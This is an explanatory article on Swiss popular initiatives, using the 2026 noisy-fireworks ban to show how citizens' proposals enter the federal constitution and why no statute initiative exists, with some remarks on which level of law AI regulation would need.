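# Should AI rules be written into a constitution? Lessons from Swiss popular initiatives

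## How does a Swiss citizens' proposal become part of the constitution?

Switzerland is a federal state of 26 cantons whose citizens elect a parliament and also vote directly on national questions, usually several times a year. One of their instruments is the popular initiative. If 100,000 citizens sign a proposal to amend the federal constitution within 18 months, the proposal goes to a national vote, and if it wins, its text enters the constitution. At federal level citizens have no such right for ordinary laws, a gap with a long history. A group that wants binding national rules on artificial intelligence, and cannot persuade parliament to pass them, therefore has to write them as constitutional text. ("Constitution" here means the basic law of a state, and has nothing to do with the documents of that name that AI companies use to shape their models.)

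Most initiatives fail at the ballot. A ban on noisy fireworks, which voters approved on 29 November 2026, is a convenient example of one that succeeded because it went through nearly every stage of the procedure, including a parliamentary compromise that collapsed at the last moment.

### Three levels of federal law

Parliament or 100,000 citizens can propose a change to the constitution, Switzerland's highest law, but every amendment needs a national vote. When parliament proposes the change, the vote is automatic and is called a mandatory referendum. According to ch.ch, the official information site for citizens, any amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, known as the double majority. The result in each canton decides how that canton counts. Six of the 26 cantons count as half, so there are 23 cantonal votes and an amendment needs 12. Uri, with fewer than 40,000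 inhabitants, has the same one vote as Zurich, with more than 1.5 million.

Federal acts, the ordinary laws, come next. Parliament passes them by simple majority in each of its two chambers, the National Council and the Council of States. A new act takes effect unless 50,000 citizens demand a vote on it within 100 days. A simple majority of voters decides this optional referendum, and no majority of cantons is required. Ordinances rank lowest. The Federal Council, the seven-member government, uses them to fill in the details of acts and can change them without parliament or a popular vote.

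The ballot of 29 November 2026 included all the kinds of vote just described. According to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise* (2026), voters accepted the fireworks initiative and rejected another on the taxation of married couples. They also rejected a rise in value-added tax, which required a mandatory referendum because the constitution caps the tax. Looser rules on arms exports passed with 54.3% of the vote and did not need a majority of cantons, because they changed only a federal act.

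Fireworks rules used to sit entirely on the two lower levels. The Federal Council (Bundesrat)'s formal opinion on the initiative, *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Für eine Einschränkung von Feuerwerk»* (2024), describes them. Under the Explosives Act of 1977, manufacturers and importers need a federal permit, and cantons may restrict retail sales. The Explosives Ordinance of 2000 sorts fireworks into four hazard classes and sets minimum ages of 12, 16 and 18 for buyers of the three classes open to the public. Technical standards behind the ordinance limit loudness to 120 decibels, measured at a distance of 1, 8 or 25 metres depending on the class. More exact rules were placed at lower levels, where they were easier to correct.

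Lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change than ordinary law. People usually entrench a rule to protect it, since a later parliament cannot simply repeal it. The drawback is rigidity, because correcting a rule that no longer fits takes time and political effort. Officials can revise the 120-decibel limit if it turns out to be badly chosen, but if it were in the constitution, revising it would take a national vote and a double majority.

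### The timetable

*Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (2025), a fact sheet by parliament's staff (Parlamentsdienste), sets out the legal time limits. The dates for the fireworks initiative come from official documents and the campaign's website, *Ja zur Einschränkung von Feuerwerk* (Feuerwerksinitiative).

| Stage | Legal time limit | Fireworks initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Formal check by the Federal Chancellery | – | 19 April 2022 |
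| Collection of 100,000 signatures | 18 months from official publication | 3 May 2022 to 3 November 2023 |
| Government's opinion | 1 year after submission; 18 months if it drafts a counter-proposal | 16 October 2024 |
| Parliament's decision | 30 months after submission; up to 1 year more if a chamber has adopted a counter-proposal | 19 June 2026 |
| National vote | 10 months after parliament's decision; up to 16 in federal election years | 29 November 2026 |

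The fireworks initiative took four years and almost seven months from the first day of signature collection to the vote. The campaigners used 18 months of that time. The government and parliament together used more than 31 months, which is over the ordinary limit of 30, so parliament must have used part of the extra year. An initiative that took all the time allowed in the table, including extensions, would need six years and four months.

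### Collecting the signatures

An initiative begins with a committee of 7 to 27 voters, who write the text and register it with the Federal Chancellery, the government's central administrative office. The Chancellery has the text translated and checks that the signature sheet meets the formal requirements. In a typical ruling, published on the federal law portal (Fedlex, 2018), it confirmed that the sheet for an initiative against tobacco advertising had a space for the signer's canton and commune, the full wording of the initiative, a clause permitting withdrawal, a warning that bribery and forgery in signature collection are crimes, and the names and addresses of the committee members. Parliament decides whether the content is admissible only after the signatures have been collected.

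The fireworks initiative began with Roman Huber, a dog trainer from the canton of Aargau, who campaigned for it for six years (Hartmann, *Er bringt das Feuerwerk zum Schweigen*, 2026). Four animal protection organisations backed him. Collecting signatures on paper is slow because voters fill in their names by hand, each commune needs its own sheet, and communal officials then check every signer against the electoral register. After a year the campaign had only about 75,000 signatures (Schweizer Bauer, *Feuerwerksinitiative*, 2023). It handed in its sheets exactly 18 months after the start, and the Chancellery counted 137,193 valid signatures.

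The government then had a year to give its opinion, which is only advisory and could not stop the initiative. It recommended rejection and offered no alternative of its own. Its main argument was that cantons and communes already had the powers they needed. Nine of the ten largest cities restricted fireworks, and Davos had banned noisy ones by local vote in 2020. The government also pointed to tradition, since fireworks are part of the national holiday on 1 August and, increasingly, of New Year's Eve.

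### What parliament may and may not do

Parliament decides whether an initiative is valid and recommends a yes or a no, but it may not change the wording. According to the Parlamentsdienste, this is because an initiative is addressed to the people and the cantons, not to parliament. The underlying rule is in Article 139 of droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* (1999), which also lets citizens submit a general proposal and leave the drafting to parliament. No committee has submitted a general proposal since 1980. In practice, the people who launch an initiative write the constitutional text themselves, before they collect the first signature. The fireworks article that voters accepted in November 2026 had the same wording as in spring 2022. Four years of hearings and debate could have exposed a drafting mistake, but the only remedies would have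 been to withdraw the initiative or vote it down.

The grounds for declaring an initiative invalid are few:

- It must keep to one form, either a finished draft or a general proposal.
- Its parts must belong together in substance, so that voters do not have to accept one demand in order to get an unrelated one.
- It must respect mandatory international law. This is a small core of norms, including the bans on genocide, torture, slavery and wars of aggression, and it does not extend to ordinary treaties.

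Since the popular initiative took its present form in 1891, parliament has struck down four initiatives entirely and one in part. One of the four, which called for a pause in military spending, was struck down because nobody could have carried it out in the time it allowed. That requirement was a modest, unwritten addition to the list of conditions. No condition requires a subject to be important enough for a constitution or limits how detailed the text can be. The fireworks initiative easily met all the conditions.

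### Counter-proposals

Parliament can put forward two kinds of alternative. With a direct counter-proposal, it drafts a rival constitutional article, and voters see both texts on the same ballot. On 8 March 2026, for example, the ballot included an initiative on the supply of cash and a direct counter-proposal to it (see the government's voting booklet, Bundesrat, *Volksabstimmung 8. März 2026*). Since 1987 voters have been able to approve both texts and mark in a tie-break question which they prefer. If both pass, the tie-break decides. If voters and cantons disagree on the tie-break, officials add each text's percentage of the popular vote to its percentage of the cantonal votes, and the larger sum wins. Suppose 52% of voters prefer the initiative, but 13 of the 23 cantonal votes go to the counter-proposal. The initiative then has 95.5 (52 + 43.5) and the counter-proposal has 104.5 (48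 + 56.5), so the counter-proposal enters the constitution.

An indirect counter-proposal is usually a federal act and does not appear on the ballot next to the initiative. Parliament normally provides that it can take effect only if the committee withdraws the initiative or voters reject it. By withdrawing, campaigners give up the vote in exchange for getting part of what they want soon, in ordinary law. Because voters can still reject the act in an optional referendum, committees have been able since 2010 to withdraw on the condition that the initiative goes ahead if the act is rejected. In the 2019–2023 legislative term, parliament dealt with 22 initiatives and answered 13 of them with indirect counter-proposals. Committees withdrew five of those 13 initiatives.

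For a long time the fireworks initiative looked likely to end the same way. In April 2025 the responsible committee of the Council of States backed an indirect counter-proposal by 10 votes to 1, following its sister committee in the National Council (Graber, *Böller haben vielleicht bald ausgeknallt*, 2025). The draft would have amended the Explosives Act, mainly by banning fireworks that only make a bang, as the cantonal government of Basel-Stadt noted in *Indirekter Gegenentwurf zur Feuerwerks-Initiative* (2025). A minority on the National Council's committee wanted to go further by banning all noisy fireworks at private events and requiring professionals to get a permit for public displays (Basel jetzt, *Nationalratskommission will ein Böllerverbot mit Augenmass*, 2025).

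Majorities in both chambers had earlier supported the bill, but on 19 June 2026, the last day of the summer session, the National Council rejected it in the final vote. SRF's *Feuerwerksinitiative kommt ohne Gegenvorschlag vors Volk* reports that the right-wing SVP, the Greens and the centre-right FDP together had enough votes to defeat it. The SVP opposed any new federal rules and had fought both the initiative and the bill. The Greens had wanted the ban in a federal act rather than the constitution, but they thought the bill had become worthless. Kilian Baumann, a Green member, said it would not have covered 90% of fireworks. A week later the campaigners decided to take their initiative to a popular vote.

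The outcome is odd given what the participants wanted. The government wanted no new rule. The Greens, who sympathised with the ban, would have preferred an ordinary law. The rule ended up in the constitution because parliament could not agree on a statute strong enough to get the initiative withdrawn, which left a constitutional amendment as the only text voters could accept.

### The vote and the new article

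On 29 November 2026, 59.8% of voters and a majority in every canton approved the ban on private fireworks, giving it the required double majority. Among the cantonal results in La Télé's *La Suisse approuve à 59,8 % l'interdiction des feux d'artifice privés* (2026), support ranged from 52.9% in Ticino to 70.2% in Basel-Stadt.

The new Article 74a comes right after the constitution's article on environmental protection. Its official wording is in parliament's decree, the *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «Für eine Einschränkung von Feuerwerk»* (Bundesversammlung, 2026). The article begins, in translation, "The sale and use of fireworks that produce noise are prohibited." It lets cantonal authorities grant exemptions for events "of supraregional importance" and leaves enforcement mainly to the cantons. A transitional clause requires the implementing rules to be in force within two years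 of the vote.

Parliament, which had recommended a no, must now write the law. The article contains no decibel figure and no list of products. Almost all fireworks make some noise, and the government had already told voters, in the Bundesrat's *Feuerwerksinitiative*, that the text leaves open which ones count. The campaigners say that Bengal lights and ordinary fountains should stay legal. Beck (2026) points out in *Schweiz sagt Ja zur Feuerwerksinitiative* that the text also leaves open which events qualify for an exemption. Existing local rules continue to apply in the meantime, including on New Year's Eve 2026. The new rules are due by 29 November 2028, more than six and a half years after the first signature.

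Switzerland's constitution now contains a noise rule for firecrackers. Parliament and the government will define "noise" in an act or an ordinance, and they can change the definition later in the same way. But the ban itself and the restriction of exemptions to large events are fixed in the constitution. Suppose that in ten years most people want to let families set off rockets on 1 August again. If the counter-proposal had passed, parliament could have allowed this by amending the Explosives Act, which would have required at most the approval of a simple majority of voters. On a plain reading of Article 74a, it now takes another constitutional amendment, approved by a majority of voters nationally and by 12 cantonal votes.

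## Why can Swiss citizens propose constitutional amendments but not federal laws?

Swiss citizens have been able to draft constitutional amendments since 1891. They have never had a working right to propose an ordinary federal law (a statute initiative), although an official draft constitution included the idea in 1872 and politicians have revived it many times since. The most common objection is that small cantons would lose the protection of the double majority.

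### How the gap arose

The constitution of 1848 allowed 50,000 citizens to request a revision, but not to propose their own text. It was unclear whether they could ask for a change to a single article or only for a new constitution. Several cantons had wanted clearer wording, but the majority thought this unnecessary.

In 1872 the government and parliament put a fully revised constitution to the vote. Rielle (2010), in *«Begräbnis erster Klasse» für weitere Mitspracherechte des Volkes*, reports that both wanted citizens to be able to demand the passage, amendment or repeal of federal acts. Voters rejected the draft on 12 May 1872. Opponents thought it gave the federal government too much power over the cantons, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought about letting citizens propose laws. The 1873 draft included this right again, but parliament no longer wanted to extend popular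 rights that far and removed it. Under the constitution that voters accepted in 1874, citizens could demand a vote on an act passed by parliament but could not propose one themselves.

The unclear wording of 1848 caused trouble in 1880, when citizens submitted an initiative to change the constitution's article on banknotes. The authorities treated it as a request for a total revision. Anyone who wanted a new rule on banknotes therefore had to vote to rewrite the whole constitution, and almost 70% of voters said no.

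The reform of 1891 solved this problem. The government's draft let citizens request changes to individual articles, but only in general terms. The Council of States added the right to submit a finished text, which would enter the constitution directly if voters and cantons accepted it. The National Council agreed by 71 votes to 63, and 60% of voters approved the reform. The Services du Parlement's *Fiche d'information Initiative populaire* (2025) dates the initiative for total revision to the founding of the federal state and the initiative for partial revision to 1891. There had also been calls for a statute initiative in the 1880s, but the reform covered only constitutional revision.

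The Bundesrat's *Volksbegehren für die Einführung der Gesetzesinitiative im Bund* (1960) praised the choice made in 1874 as a sensible division of labour in which parliament writes the laws and the people have the last word on them. But the reform of 1891 had already abandoned this division for the constitution. Since then, citizens have been able to write constitutional amendments but can only veto federal laws.

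### The vote of 1961

The government (Bundesrat) had once favoured a statute initiative. After the cantons of Zurich and Solothurn called for one in 1904, it proposed a constitutional article to introduce the initiative, but parliament rejected the article. The Bundesrat later attributed its early support largely to Ludwig Forrer, then federal president, who had belonged to a party especially keen on popular rights. Further attempts in parliament also failed.

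In November 1958 the Social Democrats began collecting signatures for a popular initiative to let citizens propose federal laws. After 42 days they submitted 101,891 valid signatures, just over twice the 50,000 then required. No earlier initiative had reached its target so fast. The party presented the reform as the completion of Swiss democracy, but it also hoped voters would support causes that lacked a majority in parliament.

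Under their proposal, 50,000 citizens or eight cantons could have demanded the passage, amendment or repeal of a federal act. They would have had to submit a finished draft on one subject. Parliament would have checked that the draft did not violate the constitution or a treaty, and it could have offered a counter-proposal. If parliament agreed with the draft, the draft would have become law, subject to the optional referendum. Otherwise it would have gone to a popular vote and needed a simple majority of voters, but not a majority of cantons.

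The government opposed the proposal and offered no alternative. Some of its reasons are less convincing today. It wrote that theologians of various denominations had noticed a widespread anxiety about life, which made the times unfavourable to clear legislative proposals. It also feared that rich people and powerful organisations would take over the new instrument, and it considered it irresponsible to add more votes when turnout was already poor.

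The argument about the cantons was more serious. Federal acts do not need a majority of cantons, but they do need the consent of the Council of States, where the cantons are represented. A law made by statute initiative could have passed without either. Parliament found this persuasive. The National Council recommended rejecting the proposal by 96 votes to 50, and the Council of States did so by 29 to 2.

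During the campaign, all the centre-right and right-wing parties and the main business and farmers' associations opposed the proposal. They calculated that the four or five largest cantons could outvote all the others. Supporters answered that the people are truly sovereign only if they can assert their will at any time, not just when the authorities ask. They saw a greater danger in the cartels and trade associations that already influenced the state. Only the Social Democrats and the Landesring der Unabhängigen campaigned for a yes, and even the trade union federation, a close ally of the Social Democrats, held back.

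On 22 October 1961, 70.6% of voters and every canton voted no, on a turnout of 40.1%. In Rielle's figures, opposition was strongest in the small cantons of Appenzell Innerrhoden (97.3%) and Obwalden (95.4%), as one would expect if voters there believed the warning. Support was highest in Schaffhausen, at 39.3%.

### The general popular initiative

Reformers then looked for a way to let citizens change ordinary law without bypassing parliament. Experts who drafted a new constitution in 1977 proposed that citizens submit a request in general terms and that parliament decide whether to meet it by amending the constitution or passing a federal act. They hoped this would keep minor matters out of the constitution.

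Parliament examined the idea twice. *Verzicht auf die Einführung der allgemeinen Volksinitiative* (2008), a report by the National Council's committee on political institutions (Staatspolitische Kommission des Nationalrates), gives the full history. In 1989 the National Council told the committee, without a dissenting vote, to draft the necessary amendment. Two years later the committee advised against it. It had found no satisfactory way to settle disagreements between the two chambers, to protect an initiative if parliament ignored it, or to handle counter-proposals. It also expected little demand, because campaigners clearly preferred to write their own text. The council voted 64 to 41 to drop the project.

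The government brought the idea back in 1996 as part of a larger reform of popular rights. That package failed in 1999, mainly because it tied the new rights to higher signature requirements, according to a committee report on the federal law portal Fedlex (2001). Members of both chambers then revived the general popular initiative, partly because few other reforms could win a majority. They wrote the constitutional article and left the procedure for later, without discussing what problems the implementing law might raise. In 2002 a minority in the National Council objected that the instrument was "neither fish nor fowl", because campaigners would have to leave the content largely to parliament, but the minority lost by 99 votes to 46.

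On 9 February 2003, 70.4% of voters and every canton approved the reform, on a turnout of only 29%. The government presented the implementing bill in May 2006. Suppose that 100,000 citizens had used the new right to ask for a ban on noisy fireworks:

1. Parliament would have decided whether it agreed. If it did not, voters would have decided whether the request should go ahead.
2. If the request went ahead, parliament would have had to draft the ban as a constitutional amendment, as a change to the Explosives Act, or as a mixture of both.
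3. If parliament had agreed from the start, it could also have drafted a counter-proposal at the same level of law.
4. If the campaigners thought that the draft did not do justice to their request, they could have complained to the Federal Supreme Court.
5. An amendment would then have needed a double majority. An act would have faced only the optional referendum, unless parliament had added a counter-proposal, which would have made a vote automatic.

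The two chambers might fail to agree on a text, and parliament would then appear to have ignored a request that voters had approved. Under the bill, voters would choose between the two chambers' last versions, but a draft law can fail in either chamber before there is a complete text to vote on. Mixed solutions were especially awkward because their constitutional and statutory parts needed different majorities. Court complaints required rules on how parliament should deal with the judges, and none existed. The Staatspolitische Kommission des Nationalrates calculated that more than seven years could pass between the submission of an initiative and parliament's adoption of the resulting law, and especially complex cases could take even longer.

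*Verzicht auf die Einführung der allgemeinen Volksinitiative*, the Parlamentsdienste's record of the proceedings, shows how little support was left. Adrian Amstutz of the SVP, speaking for the committee, called the bill a rude awakening. His party colleague Hermann Weyeneth said that parliament had let "constitutional aesthetes" mislead it. The National Council refused to consider the bill by 136 votes to 13 in December 2006, and the Council of States followed by 24 to 13 in March 2007. Defenders of the bill pointed out that voters had clearly approved the new right, but the procedure was still complicated.

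The committee considered two ways of saving it. Parliament could have passed a shorter law and improvised in difficult cases, but the committee thought this would invite arbitrary decisions about popular rights. Parliament could also have passed the complicated law on the assumption that nobody would use it. The committee found that dishonest and worried about what would happen if somebody did use it.

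Both chambers of parliament approved abolition in the final votes, by 178 to 1 and 42 to 0. Because the instrument was in the constitution, removing it also required a second national vote, held on 27 September 2009. The relevant articles had never come into force, so no group had been able to use them. Meanwhile, the constitution had contained two provisions with the same article number and different wording. This is a small but clear case of rigidity. Parliament had put an idea into the constitution before checking whether it could write a workable law to implement it, and correcting the mistake took more than six years.

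### Why parliament keeps saying no

Even as it was failing, the general popular initiative also helped to block a true statute initiative. Andreas Gross, a Social Democrat, proposed one in 2004. *Interventions pour une création de l'initiative législative* (Bühlmann and Hirter, 2025) recounts that the responsible committee advised against it in 2005 because it expected the general popular initiative to make it unnecessary soon. The National Council rejected Gross's proposal by 97 votes to 74 in 2006, and in December of that year it also refused to implement the general popular initiative.

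The National Council also rejected later proposals, one in 2010, another in 2014 by 116 votes to 61, and the latest in June 2022 by 119 to 70. Gabriela Suter, a Social Democrat from Aargau, had submitted the latest one in March 2021. Only the Greens, the Social Democrats and three members of a small Protestant party voted for it. Bühlmann and Hirter's 2025 dossier of such attempts lists none after hers. The proposals have come from all political camps, but their sponsors have not always had the support of their own parties. Only three members of the centre-right FDP's parliamentary group voted for the 2014 proposal, which came from their colleague Hugues Hiltpold.

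Suter mainly argued that the constitution is filling up with rules that do not belong there. She said more than half of all initiatives propose something an ordinary law could regulate, and cited the initiative against face coverings, which put a dress code into the constitution. The complaint is old. In 1986 campaigners launched an initiative for a constitutional article on removing dog mess from public ground. In the 1987 debate, a speaker mentioned speed limits as another subject that would fit better in a statute (Omnilex, 1987).

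The Swiss government, which opposed letting citizens propose federal laws, conceded in 1959 that minor rules lower people's respect for the constitution and that an initiative for laws would probably help. But it gave two reasons for not expecting too much. First, much of the detail in the constitution came from parliament itself. The articles on grain and distilled spirits, for example, were long because parliament had added conditions to reassure voters who did not trust it with new powers. Second, campaigners might still choose to amend the constitution, because their opponents would find a constitutional article harder to repeal than a law.

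A statute initiative alone would not remove the incentive to entrench rules in the constitution. In 1956 the law professor Werner Kägi proposed that parliament strike down constitutional initiatives whose content belonged in a statute. The Social Democrats did not include such a rule in their text. It would have forced parliament to decide what is important enough for a constitution.

Supporters also object to how constitutional initiatives are implemented. Hiltpold argued that turning a successful initiative into law takes a long time, and that campaigners should not be blamed for difficult implementation when they have no other route. Speakers in 1987 said that parliament can weaken a constitutional article when it writes the implementing act. With a statute initiative, voters would approve the final wording themselves.

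The role of the cantons remains the hardest problem. Parliament could require a double majority of voters and cantons for statute initiatives too, and Suter deliberately left this open. But a law proposed by citizens would then be harder to pass than one proposed by parliament, and parliament could still repeal it by simple majority, subject to the optional referendum. The double majority in the present system protects small cantons when campaigners propose a rule, but it also makes the rule harder to correct once it is adopted.

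Opponents also doubt that campaigners can write good laws. The government argued in 1959 that initiative committees settle their text in a few meetings, without the experts, cantons and associations who help shape a normal bill, and that nobody can correct it once the signature sheets are printed. These objections also apply to constitutional initiatives, but the government replied that a single article is easier to draft than a whole act. That is a fair answer for a short article that leaves the details to parliament, but a much weaker one for an article full of detailed rules, since parliament could repair a badly written act far more easily than a badly written article.

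Finally, somebody would have to check whether each proposed act respected the constitution and international law. Kurt Fluri of the FDP warned in 2022 that Switzerland has no constitutional court to do this for federal acts. Parliament could do it, as the Social Democrats proposed in 1958, but it would be judging proposals that many of its members opposed.

### Citizens' laws in the cantons

Every canton lets citizens propose both constitutional amendments and laws. Vaud was the first to let them propose laws, in 1845. Cantons often require similar numbers of signatures for the two. Bern requires 15,000 for either, while St. Gallen requires 8,000 for a constitutional amendment and 6,000 for a drafted law. Some US states, including California, also let citizens propose laws.

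Some evidence shows how people use the cantonal right, but it is old. In 1912 the law professor Walther Burckhardt concluded from the cantons' own reports that citizens in several of them had hardly proposed a law in decades. They mostly used the right to attack existing laws, often out of anger at an authority or a crime. The Bundesrat wrote in 1959 that little had changed, and quoted a practitioner who thought the right had become established only in Zurich. Hiltpold, by contrast, said in 2014 that people in the cantons valued it and used it without problems. None of this evidence shows how often campaigners chose a statute over a constitutional article when they were free to propose either.

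Even a good count would be an uncertain guide to federal politics. Cantonal amendments do not need a second majority, as federal ones do from the cantons, so a cantonal constitution offers campaigners less protection. The government noted in 1959 that in cantons where every law goes to a vote, an amendment usually needed just one more reading in the cantonal parliament than a law did. Federal campaigners would gain more from choosing the constitution, but their amendment would be harder to pass.

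### Rules that need constitutional text anyway

Cantonal parliaments can legislate on any subject within the cantons' powers, even if the cantonal constitution does not mention it, but the federal parliament needs a basis in the federal constitution. Under Article 3 of the federal constitution, the cantons keep all powers that the constitution does not give to the federal government, and under Article 42 the federal government carries out the tasks that the constitution assigns to it. A new federal task therefore needs a competence article, which gives the federal government the power to legislate, before parliament can pass an act.

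Voters and cantons accepted a constitutional basis for disability insurance in 1925, for example, on a proposal from parliament, but the federal act followed only in 1959. A statute initiative could have sped up the act, but it could not have replaced the constitutional basis. The government worried that campaigners would use statute initiatives for subjects outside federal powers to avoid the vote of the cantons.

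The federal government already had the power to regulate fireworks, so the campaigners for a fireworks ban needed a constitutional amendment only because citizens cannot propose federal laws.

The federal government already has powers over private economic activity, civil law and criminal law, so parliament could probably pass a federal act regulating companies that sell AI systems. But schools and policing are mainly cantonal matters, so a national rule on how teachers or police officers use AI might need a new constitutional article giving the federal government that power, whether parliament or citizens proposed it.

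## How often do initiatives succeed, and what have they put in the constitution?

Swiss voters and cantons accepted 22 of the 192 popular initiatives put to them between 1893, the year of the first vote, and 2014. That is the widely quoted success rate of 11.5%. Including later votes up to 29 November 2026, the total is 27 of about 245, or 11.0%.

Swiss voters have approved 27 of 245 popular initiatives, or 11.0%. This total adds ten later votes to an April 2025 count of 26 successes in 235 votes. Voters rejected two initiatives in November 2025, according to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse November 2025* (2026). They rejected three more in March 2026 and one in June, according to Grünliberale Partei Schweiz's *Parolenspiegel* (2026), a party's record of its voting recommendations and the results. Two failed in September, and one of the two in November 2026, the fireworks ban, passed. The yearbook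 Année Politique Suisse, published at the University of Bern, counted 24 successes in 226 votes by the end of 2021. Adding the later votes to that series gives 246 votes and the same 11.0% rate.

Many initiatives lose badly. Année Politique Suisse's *Die politische Zahl* (2022) reports that 108 of the 226 initiatives failed to win a single canton. In September 2026, 70.1% of voters and every canton rejected the neutrality initiative, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). But four initiatives had won every canton by 2021, and the fireworks ban became the fifth. The most popular initiative, which made 1 August a national holiday, won 84% of the vote in 1993.

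Année Politique Suisse gives the required majority of cantons as one reason why initiatives struggle to pass, but this requirement has rarely decided the result. Up to 2020, only two initiatives won the popular vote but failed to win a majority of cantons: one on protecting tenants and consumers in 1955, and one on the liability of Swiss companies for harm abroad in November 2020, which 50.7% of voters supported.

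The 11% also excludes initiatives that never reached a vote. Campaigners had launched 539 initiatives by April 2025, and 153 of them failed to collect enough signatures. The 26 that had succeeded by then were about 5% of all those launched. Année Politique Suisse reports that ten initiatives failed at the signature stage in 2013 alone, including an earlier attempt at a neutrality initiative.

### More votes, and probably a higher success rate

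Successes are spread very unevenly over time. Six initiatives passed between 1893 and 1928, one in 1949, and then none until 1982. Campaigners kept trying during that gap, and voters took an interest. Turnout for James Schwarzenbach's initiatives to limit the number of foreigners was 74.7% in 1970 and 70.3% in 1974, but both failed. Eighteen of the 27 successes date from 1990 or later.

Part of the explanation is that more initiatives now reach the ballot. About 1.3 a year came to a vote before 2001, and about four a year since. Collecting enough signatures has become easier because the number required is now a smaller share of the electorate. The original 50,000 signatures were 7.6% of eligible voters in 1891, but only about 1.6% by the early 1970s, after women had gained the vote. According to the Swiss Parliament's fact sheet, the requirement rose to 100,000 in 1977, a number that is a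 little under 2% of today's electorate.

The success rate seems to have risen as well. Counts of the early votes differ slightly, so some of these figures are approximate:

| Period | Initiatives voted on | Accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893–2000 | 140–150 | 12 | 8–9% |
| 2001–October 2014 | 40–50 | 10 | 20–25% |
| November 2014–2018 | 23 | 0 | 0% |
| 2019–November 2026 | 30 | 5 | 17% |

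Since 2001, voters have accepted about 15% of initiatives, compared with 8–9% before. With only 27 successes in all, the difference could plausibly be due to chance, and the rate has varied widely since 2001. In 2018, the news site 1815.ch reported in *Seit 2014 schaffte keine mehr die Abstimmungshürde* that ten initiatives had passed between 2002 and 2014 and none since. The next success came in March 2021.

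The subjects of successful initiatives also changed. Six of the ten successes between 2002 and 2014 concerned criminal offenders, immigration or minarets. The four most recent concern nursing care, tobacco advertising, pensions and fireworks. The successes before 2014 were therefore a poor guide to which subjects voters would accept in the following decade.

### What the accepted initiatives contain

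The first successful initiative was a narrow ban on slaughtering animals without stunning them first, which 60.1% of voters accepted in August 1893, according to the vote database Swissvotes. Its supporters presented it as animal protection, but in practice it was aimed at Jewish ritual slaughter. Numa Droz, who had recently left the government, wrote that year that Switzerland had entered an age of demagogy. In 1894, voters rejected an initiative for a right to work, with 19.8% in favor, and another on customs revenue, with 29.3% in favor.

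The table sorts all 27 accepted initiatives by the kind of rule they put in the constitution. Those that fit more than one category appear under their most prominent demand.

| Kind of rule | Accepted initiatives | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional change | Proportional representation in the National Council (1918); referendums on long-term treaties (1921); limits on emergency legislation (1949); UN membership (2002) | 4 |
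| General principle or mandate | Price supervision (1982); control of immigration (2014); support for nursing (2021) | 3 |
| Specific ban | Slaughter without stunning (1893); absinthe (1908); gambling houses (1920); building on protected moors (1987); new road capacity for transit through the Alps (1994); minarets (2009); certain payments to executives of listed companies (2013); work with children by convicted child sex offenders (2014); face coverings in public (2021); tobacco advertising that reaches minors (2022); noisy fireworks (2026) | 11 |
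| Other specific rule | National holiday on 1 August (1993); lifelong detention of certain dangerous offenders (2004); no time limit for prosecuting sexual crimes against children (2008); deportation of foreign offenders (2010) | 4 |
| Numerical limit or amount | Maximum stake for gambling in spa resorts (1928); second homes limited to 20% of a commune's housing (2012); a 13th monthly pension payment each year (2024) | 3 |
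| Moratorium with an end date | New nuclear power plants (1990); genetically modified organisms in farming (2005) | 2 |

Twenty of the 27 are specific rules, limits or moratoria. Only three mainly set a general aim and left parliament to decide how to achieve it. The 2014 immigration article is a borderline case because it required annual ceilings on immigration but did not set the numbers.

The gambling limit shows how a number in a constitution can become outdated. In 1928 voters allowed spa resorts to offer gambling with stakes of up to two francs. Raising the limit to five francs took another national vote, in 1958, and in 1993 voters removed the constitutional ban on casinos. Inflation was enough to make the original limit outdated, even if nobody thought it had been a mistake. This is less of a problem for the 13th pension. The constitution fixes the number of payments, as the Swiss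 Federal Council's *Initiative for a 13th OASI pension payment* explains, so the extra payment rises with the pension.

### Which of them could have been ordinary laws?

As with fireworks, an initiative could have been a statute if the federal government already had the power to regulate its subject. About 12 of the 27 accepted initiatives meet this test, though other lawyers might classify some of them differently.

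Four of the 12 deal with punishing or deporting offenders. Voters gave the federal government power over criminal law in 1898, with 72.4% in favour according to Swissvotes. They gave it power over civil law, which includes company law, on the same day. A fifth initiative limits executives' pay, which parliament could therefore have done by passing an act. The other seven are the initiatives on immigration, nursing, tobacco advertising, pensions and fireworks, and the two moratoria. Parliament had already passed acts on executive pay, nursing and tobacco advertising as indirect counter-proposals, but voters preferred the constitutional texts.

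Voters have accepted 18 initiatives since 1990. Twelve of them, or two thirds, needed constitutional text mainly because citizens cannot propose federal laws. No initiative accepted before 1990 falls into this group. The two-thirds share roughly fits Gabriela Suter's estimate of more than half, although she also counted failed initiatives.

Her own example, a ban on face coverings, is less clear. It looks like ordinary legislation, but the cantons largely regulate behaviour in public places, so a general federal ban probably did need a new constitutional basis. The minaret ban probably needed one too, because the cantons regulate building. The federal government had only partial powers over second homes, moors and Alpine transit. In a federal state, a rule can need constitutional text even if it is too detailed for a constitution.

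Some of the older bans later moved to ordinary law. In 1973 voters replaced the article on slaughter with a general federal power over animal protection, and the ban is now in the Animal Protection Act. The complete revision of 1999 removed the absinthe ban from the constitution. Parliament then repealed the remaining statutory ban, and absinthe became legal again in 2005. Both rules could clearly work as statutes, but they were in the constitution for at least eighty years first.

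### Influence without a victory

The success rate counts only initiatives that enter the constitution, but campaigners can also get part of what they want by threatening a vote. By April 2025, 370 initiatives had collected enough signatures, and their committees had withdrawn 108 of them, often because parliament had offered a counter-proposal.

The Glacier Initiative, a recent example, would have written into the constitution a target of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 and a ban on fossil fuels from that year, with some exceptions. Parliament responded with a climate act that contained the target but not the ban. The committee withdrew its initiative on condition that the act took effect. Opponents demanded a referendum, and 59.1% of voters approved the act in June 2023. The statistics count the initiative as withdrawn, although its committee got a national climate target, which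 parliament can amend like any other law.

Counting all 108 withdrawals as successes would overstate how often initiatives succeed. Committees sometimes withdraw because they expect to lose, or because events have made their demand obsolete. Parliament may also have been planning to act anyway, and it can claim to have met a demand while leaving out the part that mattered most to the campaigners. Année Politique Suisse attributes four withdrawals in 2013 to something parliament had done. Measuring how much those initiatives contributed would require comparing each bill with what parliament would have passed without them, which is largely guesswork.

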